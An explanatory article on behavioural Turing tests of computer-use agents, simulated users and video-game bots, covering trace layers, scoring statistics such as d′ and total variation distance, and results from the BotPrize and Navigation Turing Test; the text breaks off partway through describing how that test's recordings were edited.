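# Turing-style tests of simulated users and computer-use agents, judged on recorded behaviour

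## What a behavioural Turing test is

In a behavioural Turing test, a judge must tell a machine from a person by what each does, not only by what each says. For example, the judge might watch two screen recordings of someone ordering a phone charger from an online shop. In both, a cursor crosses the page, a search term appears letter by letter, results scroll past and an order goes through. A person made one recording, and the other comes from a computer-use agent, which is an AI system that operates software through its interface by clicking, typing, scrolling or touching. The judge has to say which is which.

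The cursor might linger over a review in one recording and go straight to the "buy" button in the other. One shopper might mistype the street name and go back to fix it. The judge may well mistake such details for signs of a person.

### From typed answers to actions

The idea goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the British mathematician Alan Turing described a party game for three. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them questions, reads their typed answers and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Researchers today mostly run a simpler version, in which the interrogator has to tell a person from a machine. Philosophers still dispute whether success in it would show thought.

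Turing deliberately excluded bodies and physical skills from his test. Typing hid the players' voices, and they could boast of their strength, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. A behavioural Turing test drops the rule against demonstrations, but the judge sees only what the player does through a mouse, keyboard, touchscreen or game controller.

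Even Turing's typed test showed some behaviour beyond word choice. In one of his sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Both the pause and the mistake look human.

### The parts of a test

Any test of this kind has seven parts. In the shop example, the subject is the agent and the task is to order a charger. The human comparison group is the set of people whose sessions define what counts as human; regular customers would set a different standard from first-time visitors. The trace records each session's inputs and their times, and sometimes the screens or messages around them. The judge gives the verdict and may be a person, a language model or a detector, meaning a classifier trained or written to separate machine traces from human ones.

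Tests also differ in the judge's task. The judge can look at one trace and decide whether it came from a person or a machine, or look at one of each and pick the human, which is called two-alternative forced choice. Walsh (2017), in *The Meta-Turing Test*, notes that readers have found both formats in Turing's paper.

The last part is the score. For forced choices, this is usually the pass rate, the share of choices in which the judge takes the machine's trace for the human one. Guessing would produce a pass rate of 50%. Turing set no pass mark, but he forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Later organisers turned that forecast into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of the judges. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy passed under that rule, largely by dodging questions.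 Walsh considers the threshold too low and proposes 50% for the paired format.

The judge can be a machine instead of a person. In a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, a computer decides whether the visitor is human. Stuart Watt proposed a related idea in 1996, the inverted Turing test, in which a machine acts as judge and passes if it can tell people from machines in the cases where people can, and only in those cases.

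### The layers of a trace

"What the shopper did" can mean several things, depending on how closely one looks. Hilbert and Redmiles, in *Extracting Usability Information from User Interface Events* (2000), distinguish six levels, from the finger pressing a key up to the user's goal. Four layers are enough for most purposes here:

- Raw input events: a key went down, or the pointer was at these coordinates at this millisecond.
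- Actions: what the inputs amount to on the screen, such as pressing "add to basket" or filling in the postcode.
- Methods: the route a user takes to get something done, where several routes exist.
- Goals: what the session is for, such as placing an order.

The method a user chooses for a task is easy to overlook. Hilbert and Redmiles imagine a program in which a user can print with one click on a toolbar button, or open a print window (from a menu or with a keyboard shortcut) and press OK. Two logs can each contain four print jobs without sharing a single event. The two users would look completely different if their logs were compared event by event, but identical if only their goals were compared.

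An analyst also can't always reconstruct one layer from another afterwards. A log of actions doesn't preserve the rhythm of the typing. Raw events can be misread, since someone who presses the tab key repeatedly to get from the top of a form to the bottom moves the input focus several times but shifts their attention only once. Either log may also lack context that somebody had to capture at the time, such as the text of an error message when the log shows only that an error window opened.

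An agent can resemble people at one layer and not at another. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), language-model agents playing customers completed their shopping tasks, but an agent and a human participant chose exactly the same product in only 1.3% of cases. That figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which two people choose the same product, since shoppers also differ from one another. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six web agents and found that they generally used keyboard controls rather than mouse movements, except for Skyvern, which behaved more like a person.

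### Simulated users, and the reasons for testing

A computer-use agent normally works on somebody's behalf, and if the charger arrives, it has done its job. A simulated user is a program that plays the part of a human user, usually to test or train another system, and for that job buying the charger is not enough. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, define such a program as a function π that takes the present state of affairs and returns the next action:

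π : (T, U, S, H) → A

T is the task, S is the system (here the shop's website), H is the history of the session so far, and A is an action the system allows at that point. U is information about the user, such as age, preferences and skill with computers. Given the same task and shop, a hurried student and a cautious first-time buyer should produce different traces. A simulated shopper that clicks through a real site is both a simulated user and a computer-use agent, while a simulated user of a chat assistant may only type messages.

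Researchers run behavioural Turing tests for three reasons, and the most common in recent work is to check whether a simulated user can stand in for people. Studies with real participants are expensive, and people who repeat a test have already learned from the first attempt. Designers therefore use simulated shoppers to test website features and compare page designs, as *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) describes. The paper set out to compare language models' actions with 31,865 real shopping sessions, because believable behaviour may still differ from what people do step by step. Balog and Zhai argue that the results cannot be trusted unless simulated users match real ones in both broad strategies and small actions such as clicks. They do not require a perfect match, since a rough simulator may still rank two search engines in the right order.

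Another reason is to make characters and assistants behave naturally. A game studio may want a computer-controlled opponent that moves like a human player, but it only has to seem human to the people playing. A difference in input timing that they don't notice doesn't harm the game, though it could ruin a simulated user.

Website owners, by contrast, want to tell people from machines. For *FP-Agent* (2026), researchers built a website that serves every visitor, human or agent, a separate copy of its pages, so that they know for certain whose actions their script has recorded. A detector that is right 95% of the time is good news for a website owner, but it means the builder of a simulated user still has faults to fix.

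### Live tests and recordings

Turing's interrogator can choose each question in the light of the last answer. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) gives this live form of the test a mathematical definition. A judge B exchanges messages with an unknown partner. With probability 1/2 the partner is another copy of B, and with probability 1/2 it is an agent A with instructions to imitate B. Then A counts as indistinguishable, within a margin ε, if

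Pr[B judges correctly] ≤ 1/2 + ε.

With people in the place of B, this is close to the ordinary Turing test. In 2026, UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reported a large live test of that sort, in which interrogators chatted with a person and a language model side by side for five minutes, or fifteen in a repeat of the experiment. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a character to play, and 36% of the time when they did not.

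In a displaced test, the judge sees only a record of the interaction and cannot question or provoke the subject. Most behavioural tests work this way, since watching a cursor live adds little if the judge cannot interfere. A live judge of the two shoppers could mark the charger as sold out halfway through and watch what each does next. Researchers can recover some of this ability to provoke the subject by building a provocation into the task. *Whose Agent Are You?* included a page where a button appears only when the mouse hovers over a panel, and just two of the agents clicked it. But researchers have to design such a trap before the recording starts, and they cannot adjust it in response to what the subject has just done.

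In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) examined how much a judge loses by reading a typed conversation instead of taking part in it. They drew 500 transcripts from more than 6,000 live games, half with a human witness (the party under questioning) and half with a machine. The machines were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 under various instructions, and ELIZA, a pattern-matching chatbot from the 1960s. For the displaced test, 109 students each read 50 transcripts and judged whether each witness was a human or a machine. For the inverted test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the same 500 transcripts.

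| Judge | Correct verdicts | "Human" verdicts on the best GPT-4 witness |
|---|---|---|
| People in the live games | 64.8% | 50.9% |
| People reading transcripts | 48.6% | 78% |
| GPT-4 reading transcripts | 36.4% | 70.9% |

GPT-3.5 did even worse, at 31.4%. The students called real people human 58.2% of the time, which was less often than they called the best machine witness human. They correctly identified ELIZA as a machine 85% of the time, and both models did so every time.

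GPT-4's accuracy of 36.4% was below chance, since half the witnesses were human and random guessing would have scored 50%. Reversing every verdict would have raised its accuracy to 63.6%, nearly that of the people who had held the conversations. The transcripts therefore contained usable differences between human and AI witnesses, but GPT-4 tended to associate them with the wrong kind of witness.

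The drop from 64.8% to 48.6% is harder to interpret. Rathi and colleagues point out that the live interrogators came through social media while the readers were psychology students taking part for course credit, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort. The 50.9% is also partly an artefact, because they chose the transcripts so that the live verdicts on that witness split evenly. Practice seems to help too, since the students improved over the session without feedback, and GPT-4 reached 58% on a sample of 50 transcripts when it read them in sequence and could see its earlier verdicts. The best result on the full set, 69%, came from a statistical measure of how much less probable a message becomes after small changes to its wording, but the researchers picked the cut-off on the same 500 transcripts, which inflates the figure.

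Newer models judge far better than those. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) turned the 2026 live test into 557 pairs of transcripts, each pair with one human and one machine witness. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the human in 77.9% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%, against 48.3% for GPT-4. The human verdicts, apparently those of the original live interrogators, were right 54.6% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was the most accurate at 89.4%, but it scored only 59% on pairs with ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 always judged correctly. Both of those models had trouble with other pairs. When the machine witness had a character to play, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 95.8% to 59%. Both models are also newer than the witnesses they judged, and their training data may have included those witnesses' writing.

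When one judge can tell a model's answers from a person's and another cannot, the second has missed a real difference. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea. Across two series of studies, 3,824 people saw pairs of written answers to short stories about deception, irony and the like, one from a person and one from a GPT model. People found GPT-5's answers harder to pick out than GPT-4's, and their sensitivity, a measure on which zero means guessing, fell from 1.36 to 0.77. GPT-5 scored 2.09 when judging its own generation's answers. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation could still separate people from GPT-5 with 92.5% accuracy, so the answers did differ in ways that people mostly missed.

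Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer, whether it was asked to find the machine's or the human's. As a result, it did better than chance at finding the machine's answer and worse than chance at finding the human's. A similar habit might explain part of its inverted score in 2024.

Human judges sometimes do better than machine judges. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, people were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45% and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. A judge's accuracy on typed conversation is thus a poor predictor of its accuracy on speech, and probably no better a predictor of its accuracy on clicks and cursor paths.

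## How judgements are turned into a score

Suppose a judge looks at 200 shopping sessions one at a time, 100 by people and 100 by an agent, and gives the right verdict on 120 of them. The judge's accuracy is 60%. What that tells us about the agent depends on how readily the judge says "human", how long the sessions were and whether other judges would do as well. Researchers mostly use five scores:

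| Score | What it measures | Value if the judge cannot tell | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single traces | Share of right verdicts when the judge sees one trace at a time | 50%, with equal numbers of each kind | Settings where sessions arrive one by one |
| Pass rate | Share of forced choices in which the judge takes the machine's trace for the human one | 50% | Tests with human judges |
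| Turing distance | Percentage points between the judge's accuracy and 50%, in either direction | 0 | Ranking simulated users |
| Rating | A position on a scale, such as 1 to 7 | The midpoint, if the scale compares two traces | Tracking small improvements |
| Detector accuracy | Share of traces that a classifier labels correctly | 50%, with equal numbers of each kind | Logs too detailed for people to read |

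### Judging one trace or two

The judge with 60% accuracy might have recognised 60 of the 100 people and 60 of the 100 agent sessions. A more lenient judge, who hates to call a person a machine, might have recognised 90 people and only 30 agent sessions. Both score 60%, but they don't separate the two groups equally well. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint sights and sounds, separates a judge's sensitivity from the judge's leanings:

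d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The sensitivity score d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of human traces the judge calls human, F is the share of machine traces it calls human, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The even-handed judge has a d′ of 0.51 and the lenient judge 0.76, so the lenient judge is better at telling human traces from machine traces.

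An accuracy figure for only human partners, or only AI partners, can mislead. In *Human or Not?* (2023), an online game with over 1.5 million players, people correctly identified human partners 73% of the time. A player who called every partner human would have scored 100% on those games.

A forced choice largely removes this problem, because a judge who sees one trace of each kind can't call both human. Most perception laboratories prefer forced choices for this reason, even though single verdicts give more precise estimates from the same number of trials (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015, *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*). A judge can still favour whichever trace comes first, so researchers have to vary the order.

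Accuracy in the two formats is not comparable. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width and the judge has no leaning, then

single-trace accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

forced-choice accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With a d′ of 1, the judge is right 69% of the time on single traces and 76% of the time in forced choices. The agent hasn't changed, but the judge now has two traces to go on. The pass rate is simply 100% minus forced-choice accuracy. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, use it for simulated users of coding agents, counting how often annotators pick the simulated user's session as the real one.

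In some tests, judges give a rating on a scale instead of a verdict. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate how closely simulated users' messages resembled real ones, from 1 to 5. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a seven-point scale to compare a person's reply with a machine's. A 1 means the judge thinks the person's reply is more likely to be the human one, and a 7 means the judge thinks the machine's reply is.

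A similarity rating can differ from a Turing-style verdict, because one reply can sound about as human as another but have much less to do with what that particular user wanted. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested several simulated users against recorded coding sessions. On single replies, the simulators from SWE-Together and another project, SWE-Interact, had almost the same Turing distance, at 26.3 and 26.0 points, but scored 51.3 and 35.0 out of 100 for similarity to what the real users had written.

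### Scores below chance

Kim and colleagues calculate Turing distance as |p − 50|, where p is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge identifies the real user. Accuracies of 30% and 70% both give a distance of 20, because reversing every verdict would turn one into the other, as with GPT-4's verdicts on the chat transcripts.

Using the Turing distance can change how a result is interpreted. In UC San Diego's live test, GPT-4.5's pass rate was 73% with a character to play and 36% without one, so the character seems to have made it pass. But the Turing distance was 23 points with the character and only 14 without it. The interrogators therefore separated GPT-4.5 from real people more consistently when it played the character, although they usually mistook each for the other.

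Human judges can do the task properly and still score below 50%, because they may have a wrong idea of how people behave. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) therefore goes too far in treating accuracy below 50% as a sign that the experimenters made a mistake. In the chat experiment by Wang and colleagues, people preferred the simulator's replies to the real users' 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points. The researchers do regard a large lead as a warning, since a machine that seems much more human than people may only have learned what the judge likes. For this reason, they gave no extra reward during training for ratings above 5 out of 7.

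Turing distance tends to be too high in small experiments because it ignores direction, so chance errors can't cancel out. If a judge guesses on 100 independent forced choices, the measured distance will average about 4 points, not 0.

A score of exactly 50% can also hide large differences between sessions. For example, a simulated shopper might paste in the whole address at once in half its sessions, and judges always identify it as simulated. In the other half, it might hesitate over reviews so much that judges always mistake it for the real shopper. The pass rate is 50% and the Turing distance is 0, even though the judges all gave the same answer in each session.

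To find such cases, researchers need several judgements of each item. Wang and colleagues aimed for 100 test items per dataset, with six judgements each. If every judgement were a coin toss, all six judges would agree on about 3 items in 100 (2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32). Thirty unanimous items would be strong evidence of a hidden split, even if the average score were perfect.

Scores that compare whole populations can similarly miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as replacing the user's goal or removing the user's constraints, and checked whether existing scores fell. None of the four sets of measures they tried detected more than six of the faults, and one detected none. Zhou and colleagues point out that simulated users can match real ones as a population while individual sessions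 go wrong.

### The best possible judge

All of these scores depend on who is judging. The total variation distance (TV) measures the difference between human and machine traces without reference to any particular judge. Any feature that a session either has or lacks, however complicated, may occur more often in one group than in the other, and TV is the largest such difference in frequency. It is 0 if the two groups behave identically and 1 if the best possible judge could always tell them apart.

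Suppose that 30% of human shoppers go back to correct a typing error and only 10% of agents do. A judge who says "human" whenever there is a correction will recognise 30% of the people and 90% of the agents. With equal numbers of each, that makes 60% accuracy. In general, if a judge says "human" whenever a trace has feature E,

accuracy = ½ P(E | human) + ½ [1 − P(E | machine)] = ½ + ½ [P(E | human) − P(E | machine)].

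The last bracket can never exceed TV, so the best possible judge of single traces is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. That judge says "human" whenever a person is more likely than a machine to produce the trace. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that for text, too, no detector can beat one based on the ratio of these two probabilities. But nobody can build the ideal judge for real sessions, because nobody knows the exact probabilities.

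A real judge therefore gives only a lower limit on TV. If a judge's true accuracy is a fraction a, TV is at least |2a − 1|. For instance, GPT-4's 36.4% accuracy on chat transcripts implies a TV of at least 0.27, give or take sampling error. An accuracy of 50% gives a lower limit of 0, which adds no information because TV is never negative.

The score also depends on which detector is used. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, count a phone agent as passing against a given detector when that detector's accuracy approaches 50%. In one set of their social media sessions, a rule that used only the time between actions was right 52.7% of the time, while a classifier trained on 24 features of the gestures got every trace right. Judged by the timing rule alone, the agent would have seemed almost indistinguishable from a person.

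Forced choices need a different limit. As a judge becomes more willing to say "human", the judge recognises more people but also accepts more machines, and plotting one rate against the other gives what statisticians call an ROC curve. An ideal judge's forced-choice accuracy equals the area under this curve, as *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* explains. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives an upper limit on that area, which Sadasivan and colleagues derived for AI-written text:

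area ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, accuracy can reach at most 60% on single traces and 68% in forced choices. An accuracy of 75% on single traces implies that TV is at least 0.5, but the same accuracy in forced choices implies only that it is at least 0.29.

### How length changes the score

A difference too small to notice in one click may be obvious over a whole session. Suppose each action provides a little evidence, and the judge adds it all up. Over n actions, the average gap between people and machines grows n times, but the random variation grows only √n times, because chance ups and downs partly cancel. So

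d′ for n actions = √n × d′ for one action.

If one action separates the two groups by a d′ of 0.2, the result is:

| Actions in the trace | d′ | Forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 67% |
| 25 | 1 | 76% |
| 100 | 2 | 92% |
| 400 | 4 | 99.8% |

An agent could thus come close to passing on single clicks and fail badly on sessions of 100 clicks, without behaving any differently.

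The calculation assumes that the actions are independent once we know whether a person or a machine produced the trace. Real sessions routinely break this assumption, since a slow typist is slow in every field of the form. If the evidence from any two actions has a correlation of just 0.1, 100 actions give a d′ of about 0.6 instead of 2, and forced-choice accuracy is 67% instead of 92%. Even an endless session would barely improve on that, because the additional actions would mostly repeat the same evidence.

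The length of the material judged can affect some simulators' scores more than others. Kim and colleagues had a language model judge both single replies and whole sessions. From single replies to whole sessions, the Turing distance rose from 26.3 to 47.8 points for the SWE-Together simulator, but only from 19.7 to 24.7 for SWE-WhatIf's own simulator. If the judge was right more often than wrong, those distances correspond to accuracies of 76% and 98% for SWE-Together, and 70% and 75% for SWE-WhatIf.

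The recorded sessions averaged about six user replies. If the replies were independent, the square-root rule would predict roughly 96% accuracy on whole SWE-Together sessions and 90% on whole SWE-WhatIf sessions. The prediction is close to the measured accuracy for SWE-Together but far from it for SWE-WhatIf. The comparison is rough because the single replies followed the real user's earlier messages, while in whole sessions each simulator had to build on its own earlier messages, so errors could accumulate as well as evidence.

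### When a test finds no difference

Suppose a judge makes 20 forced choices and gets 14 right. That is 70% accuracy, but it is not significantly different from chance by the usual standard, since coin tosses would give a result at least that lopsided about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the data, runs from 48% to 85%. With only 20 choices, we can't tell whether the judge is guessing or very good.

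If passing requires only that no significant difference be found, a system can pass more easily in a smaller experiment. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* attributes such a rule to Jones and Bergen, under which a machine passes if its success rate is not significantly below 50%. Wu and colleagues reason similarly when they call simulated and real coding users "generally indistinguishable" because the interval around a 46% pass rate includes 50%.

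An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the judge's accuracy is close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Before collecting any data, the researchers fix a margin, say 10 points. They declare equivalence only if they can reject both the claim that the judge's true accuracy is 40% or lower and the claim that it is 60% or higher. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits between 40% and 60%.

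A judge who gets 50 out of 100 right has an interval of about 42% to 58%, so the machine passes. The interval for the judge with 14 out of 20 extends far above 60%, so the machine doesn't pass, even though the ordinary test found no significant difference. Narrower margins need much more data. With a margin of 5 points, even a judge who scores exactly 50% must make at least 271 choices for the machine to pass, and researchers would need about 860 choices to have an 80% chance of the machine passing when the judge is guessing.

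In the Reddit part of their experiment, Wang and colleagues collected 600 human judgements of their simulator, and people picked its replies 50% of the time. The 95% interval is ±5.1 points, so the 90% interval is about ±4.3 points. The 90% interval would just fit inside a five-point margin, but they didn't fix a margin in advance.

Statistics can't determine how wide the margin should be. A margin of ten percentage points is less strict than it may sound, because it allows a forced-choice accuracy of almost 60%. That accuracy would rise to about 90% if a judge could compare 25 independent sessions by the same agent with 25 by the same person.

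### Several judgements from the same people

The interval calculations so far treat every judgement as independent. But a few people often make many judgements each, and someone who wrongly thinks typing errors prove that a user is human will repeat that mistake from one judgement to the next. Fifty judgements by one person therefore contain less information than one judgement each by fifty people.

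If each judge makes m judgements, and any two by the same judge have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose ten judges make 50 choices each and are right 55% of the time overall. If the 500 choices are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 59% and excludes chance. But if choices by the same judge have a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 3.45, to about 145 independent choices. The interval then widens to between 47% and 63%, which includes chance, so the judges' apparent ability to spot the machine may be luck.

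Traces cause the same problem when several people judge each one, since an unusually clumsy session will mislead most of them. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing their simulators target by target, instead of treating all 600 judgements as independent evidence. When each judge sees several traces and each trace is seen by several judges, the analysis has to allow for both kinds of repetition.

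Repeated runs of a language model don't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues and Dou and colleagues both show the model each pair in both orders to control for its preference for one position, but this doesn't add a second, independent judge.

### When most visitors are people

Most tests use equal numbers of human and machine traces, but a website may get far more visits from people than from agents. Suppose agents make up 5% of sessions, and a detector catches 95% of agent sessions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Out of 2,000 sessions, 100 are by agents, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 human sessions, so half of the flagged sessions are human.

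The general formula is

share of flagged sessions that are by agents = bs / [bs + (1 − b)f],

where b is the share of all sessions that are by agents, s is the share of agents that the detector catches, and f is the share of people that it wrongly flags. If the detector in the example flagged only 1% of people, 83% of its flags would be correct. If agents instead made up only 0.5% of sessions and the detector still flagged 5% of people, about 9% would be.

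Overall accuracy shows none of this. The detector in the example classifies 95% of the sessions correctly, but so does a program that never flags anyone. The (1 + TV)/2 limit doesn't apply here, because it assumes equal numbers of human and agent sessions. A test is more useful to a website owner if it reports s and f separately, so that the owner can combine them with the site's own share of agents. A forced-choice score gives neither number, because the judge knows from the start that exactly one of the two traces came from a machine.

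## Game characters judged by players and from replays

Long before computer-use agents could shop online, researchers ran behavioural Turing tests on video-game bots, which are characters controlled by a program instead of a player. Judges played against the bots in the BotPrize, a contest that began in 2008, and watched recordings in the Navigation Turing Test of 2021. These bots are too old for their scores to show what current agents can do, but the difficulties of judging bots fairly remain.

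### The first BotPrize

Game studios want convincing bots because an opponent that never misses or always does the same thing is no fun to play against. In *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, Hingston (2009) proposed testing whether people could tell a bot from a human player solely by how it played. The first contest, in December 2008, offered A$7,000 for a bot that passed.

The game was Unreal Tournament 2004, in which players run around a three-dimensional arena, pick up weapons and shoot each other. Players who die return after a short delay. Each ten-minute match had three players: a judge, a bot and a person. Over five rounds, each of the five judges met all five bots and all five people once. The people were students of moderate skill, playing for a trophy and a small cash prize. Unlike the truthful player in Turing's party game, they had no reason to help the judge.

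After each match the judge rated both opponents on a scale from 0, for a "not very humanlike bot", to 4, for a human. The judge could rate both of them human, or neither. A bot needed the top rating from four of the five judges to pass. Hingston set the mark that high because, without a forced choice, a convincing human player could in principle get the top rating from all five.

No bot passed. The bots' average ratings ranged from 0.4 to 2.4 and the people's from 2.8 to 4, so every person was rated higher than every bot. But two of the five people also missed the pass mark, each convincing only two judges, the same number as two of the bots. A pass mark that so many real people miss is a questionable measure of seeming human, although with five judges a single verdict could decide whether someone passed.

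### The reasons judges gave

Hingston also collected the judges' comments and sorted them by the clue each judge had used. Getting stuck on walls and in corners, jumping up and down on the spot under fire, and not attacking much were reliable signs of a bot. Judges were nearly always right when they took aggression, good tactics and signs of adapting as human. One human player adapted by learning where a judge liked to go and getting there first.

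Other clues misled the judges. They often looked for predictable play, which was a poor guide, and they distrusted skill. One person ran in perfect circles around a judge, who found this suspicious. Another seemed "too fast and perfect". Several programmers had given their bots deliberate weaknesses, such as missed shots, and these fooled some of the judges. One judge, who admitted to being a bad player, beat an opponent and decided that it must be a bot, because "any human should beat me". The judge was right, but the same reasoning would have mistaken a human beginner for a bot.

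The comments are suggestive at best, because there were few in each category. Many of the remarks about unnatural movement concerned a single bot that hopped on the spot because of a last-minute programming error. The judges' experience with skill may also be specific to this contest, since Hingston recruited neither beginners nor experts.

Because the judges played in the match, they could try tactics on the other players. One judge discovered a trick for escaping pursuers that worked only in that arena. It kept working on the bots, but the human players figured it out and countered it. A judge watching a recording could have seen this difference only if someone else had happened to try the trick.

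The organisers had tried to remove clues that had nothing to do with play by giving all characters the same body, replacing their names with random ones such as "player265" and switching off the chat. The random names seem to have backfired, because they floated above each character's head, apparently even when the character was invisible. One judge turned invisible, noticed that an opponent kept following, and took this as proof that the opponent was a bot. The opponent was a person who could probably still see the name tag.

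### A gun for giving verdicts

The 2009 contest had much the same outcome, with each bot fooling one judge. But it was laborious to run, and Hingston (2010), in *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots*, made judging part of the game. Players received a special gun with two settings, one for shooting bots and one for shooting people. A hit with the right setting killed the opponent and earned 10 points, ten times the reward for an ordinary kill, while a hit with the wrong setting killed the shooter and lost the shooter 10 points. Each player could use the gun only once on each opponent, and both settings looked and sounded the same to onlookers.

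The scoring gave players no reason to lean towards one verdict. If a player thinks there is a probability q that an opponent is human, choosing the "human" setting earns, on average,

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 points.

This is positive only if q is above one half. Below that, the "bot" setting is the better choice. But players could also decide whom to shoot and when, so an opponent who stayed out of sight or behaved ambiguously might get fewer verdicts than one who looked obviously mechanical.

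Under the new rules, a bot won the grand prize if more than 50% of the verdicts on it were "human". Two bots managed this in 2012, Mihai Polceanu's MirrorBot and UT^2 from the University of Texas at Austin. *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, lists the bots' scores, and UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) gives the human players' average.

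| Player in the 2012 contest | Share of "human" verdicts |
|---|---|
| MirrorBot | 52.2% |
| UT^2 | 51.9% |
| Human players, on average | 40% |
| ICE-CIG2012 | 36.0% |
| NeuroBot | 26.1% |
| GladiatorBot | 21.7% |
| AMISBot | 16.0% |

### Bots that seem more human than people

The judges sometimes mistook human players for bots. Gizmodo's *How did this game bot score higher than humans* objected that the humans should have scored 100%. That would require judges who never make this mistake, but some people play like bots, and the human players in the contest scored no points for seeming human.

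The 50% threshold is a bigger problem, because it suits only forced choices. In the BotPrize, players judged each opponent separately. If they couldn't tell bots from people, they would call both human equally often, but that rate need not be 50%. In 2012 the players called people human 40% of the time, so a bot that played exactly like those people would also have scored about 40% and would not have won the prize.

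Judges in an earlier test were far more willing to call players human. Hingston reports that John Laird and John Duchi showed eight judges videos of people and bots playing the shooting game Quake. The judges recognised the people in 16 of 18 verdicts but the bots in only 27 of 48, so they called people human 89% of the time and bots 44%. The bots' 44% was about half the human score in that test, but it would have beaten the average person's score in the 2012 BotPrize.

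Comparing each bot with the people in the same contest makes more sense. Using the human average of 40% as the baseline gives the players a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7 for AMISBot, 0.1 for ICE-CIG2012 and −0.3 for MirrorBot. They could tell AMISBot, the weakest bot, from a person fairly well, and ICE-CIG2012, the third-best, hardly at all. If anything, they were more likely to judge MirrorBot human than the actual people.

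Even that is uncertain, because the two winners received very few verdicts. MirrorBot was judged "human" in 12 of 23 verdicts and UT^2 in 14 of 27. One fewer "human" verdict would have put either bot below 50%. The 95% interval for MirrorBot runs from 33% to 71%, even if the verdicts were independent. A bot with a true rate of 40%, the same as the people, would get at least 12 "human" verdicts out of 23 about one time in six, and six bots were competing. The result is good evidence that the best bots had caught up with the human players in this contest, but weak evidence that they had overtaken them.

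There are reasons why a bot might really have overtaken the human players. *Optimising Humanness* (Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva) reports that MirrorBot looked for opponents who weren't shooting at it, since these were probably people trying to judge it. It recorded their movements and played them back after a short delay, so the judge saw an opponent that moved like a person and seemed to respond. UT^2 used recorded human movements to find its way around, and it pretended to take part in the judging. The human players, by contrast, were mainly trying to win. The abstract of *MirrorBot* attributes the bot's score partly to the copying, but the contest had no version of the bot without it, so the size of the effect is hard to establish.

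In 2014 the organisers made the test harder by letting outside viewers judge recordings as well. Each bot's final score was the average of its player score and its viewer score. MirrorBot won again but fell short of 50%. NizorBot, modelled on an expert human player, came second.

Mora and colleagues later tested both bots, along with three new ones derived from them, on video alone. Sixty-one volunteers watched seven 20-second clips. This time NizorBot came first, with 57 "human" votes out of a possible 122 (47%), and MirrorBot received 47 votes. Copying the judge may be less effective when the judge isn't in the game. But each bot appeared in only two clips, so a lucky clip could also explain the reversal. Mora and colleagues give no score for the people in the clips, so NizorBot's score can't be compared with a human one.

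### The Navigation Turing Test

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, tested only how characters find their way. Attacks and special abilities were switched off, so judges had only movement to judge by. The test used a modern commercial game with a map of about 500 by 320 metres. The character started on an island, jumped across to the main map and headed for a target in one of 16 places. People took 26 seconds or less on average.

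Seven people who knew the map well provided 140 recordings. The researchers used 100 recordings from four of the players to train and tune automatic judges, and set aside 40 from the other three for testing. Splitting by player is important because people have personal habits. If one player always kept close to the left-hand wall, a classifier could learn to treat that as a sign of a human player. It would do well on that player's other recordings but might fail on anyone else's.

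### Why the recordings needed editing

Before showing the videos to judges, Devlin and colleagues edited them according to fixed rules:

- They covered up a tag with the computer's name.
- They started each video at the moment when the character landed on the main map.
- They cut the last one to three seconds from the human videos, because the players had to stop moving to end the recording by hand.

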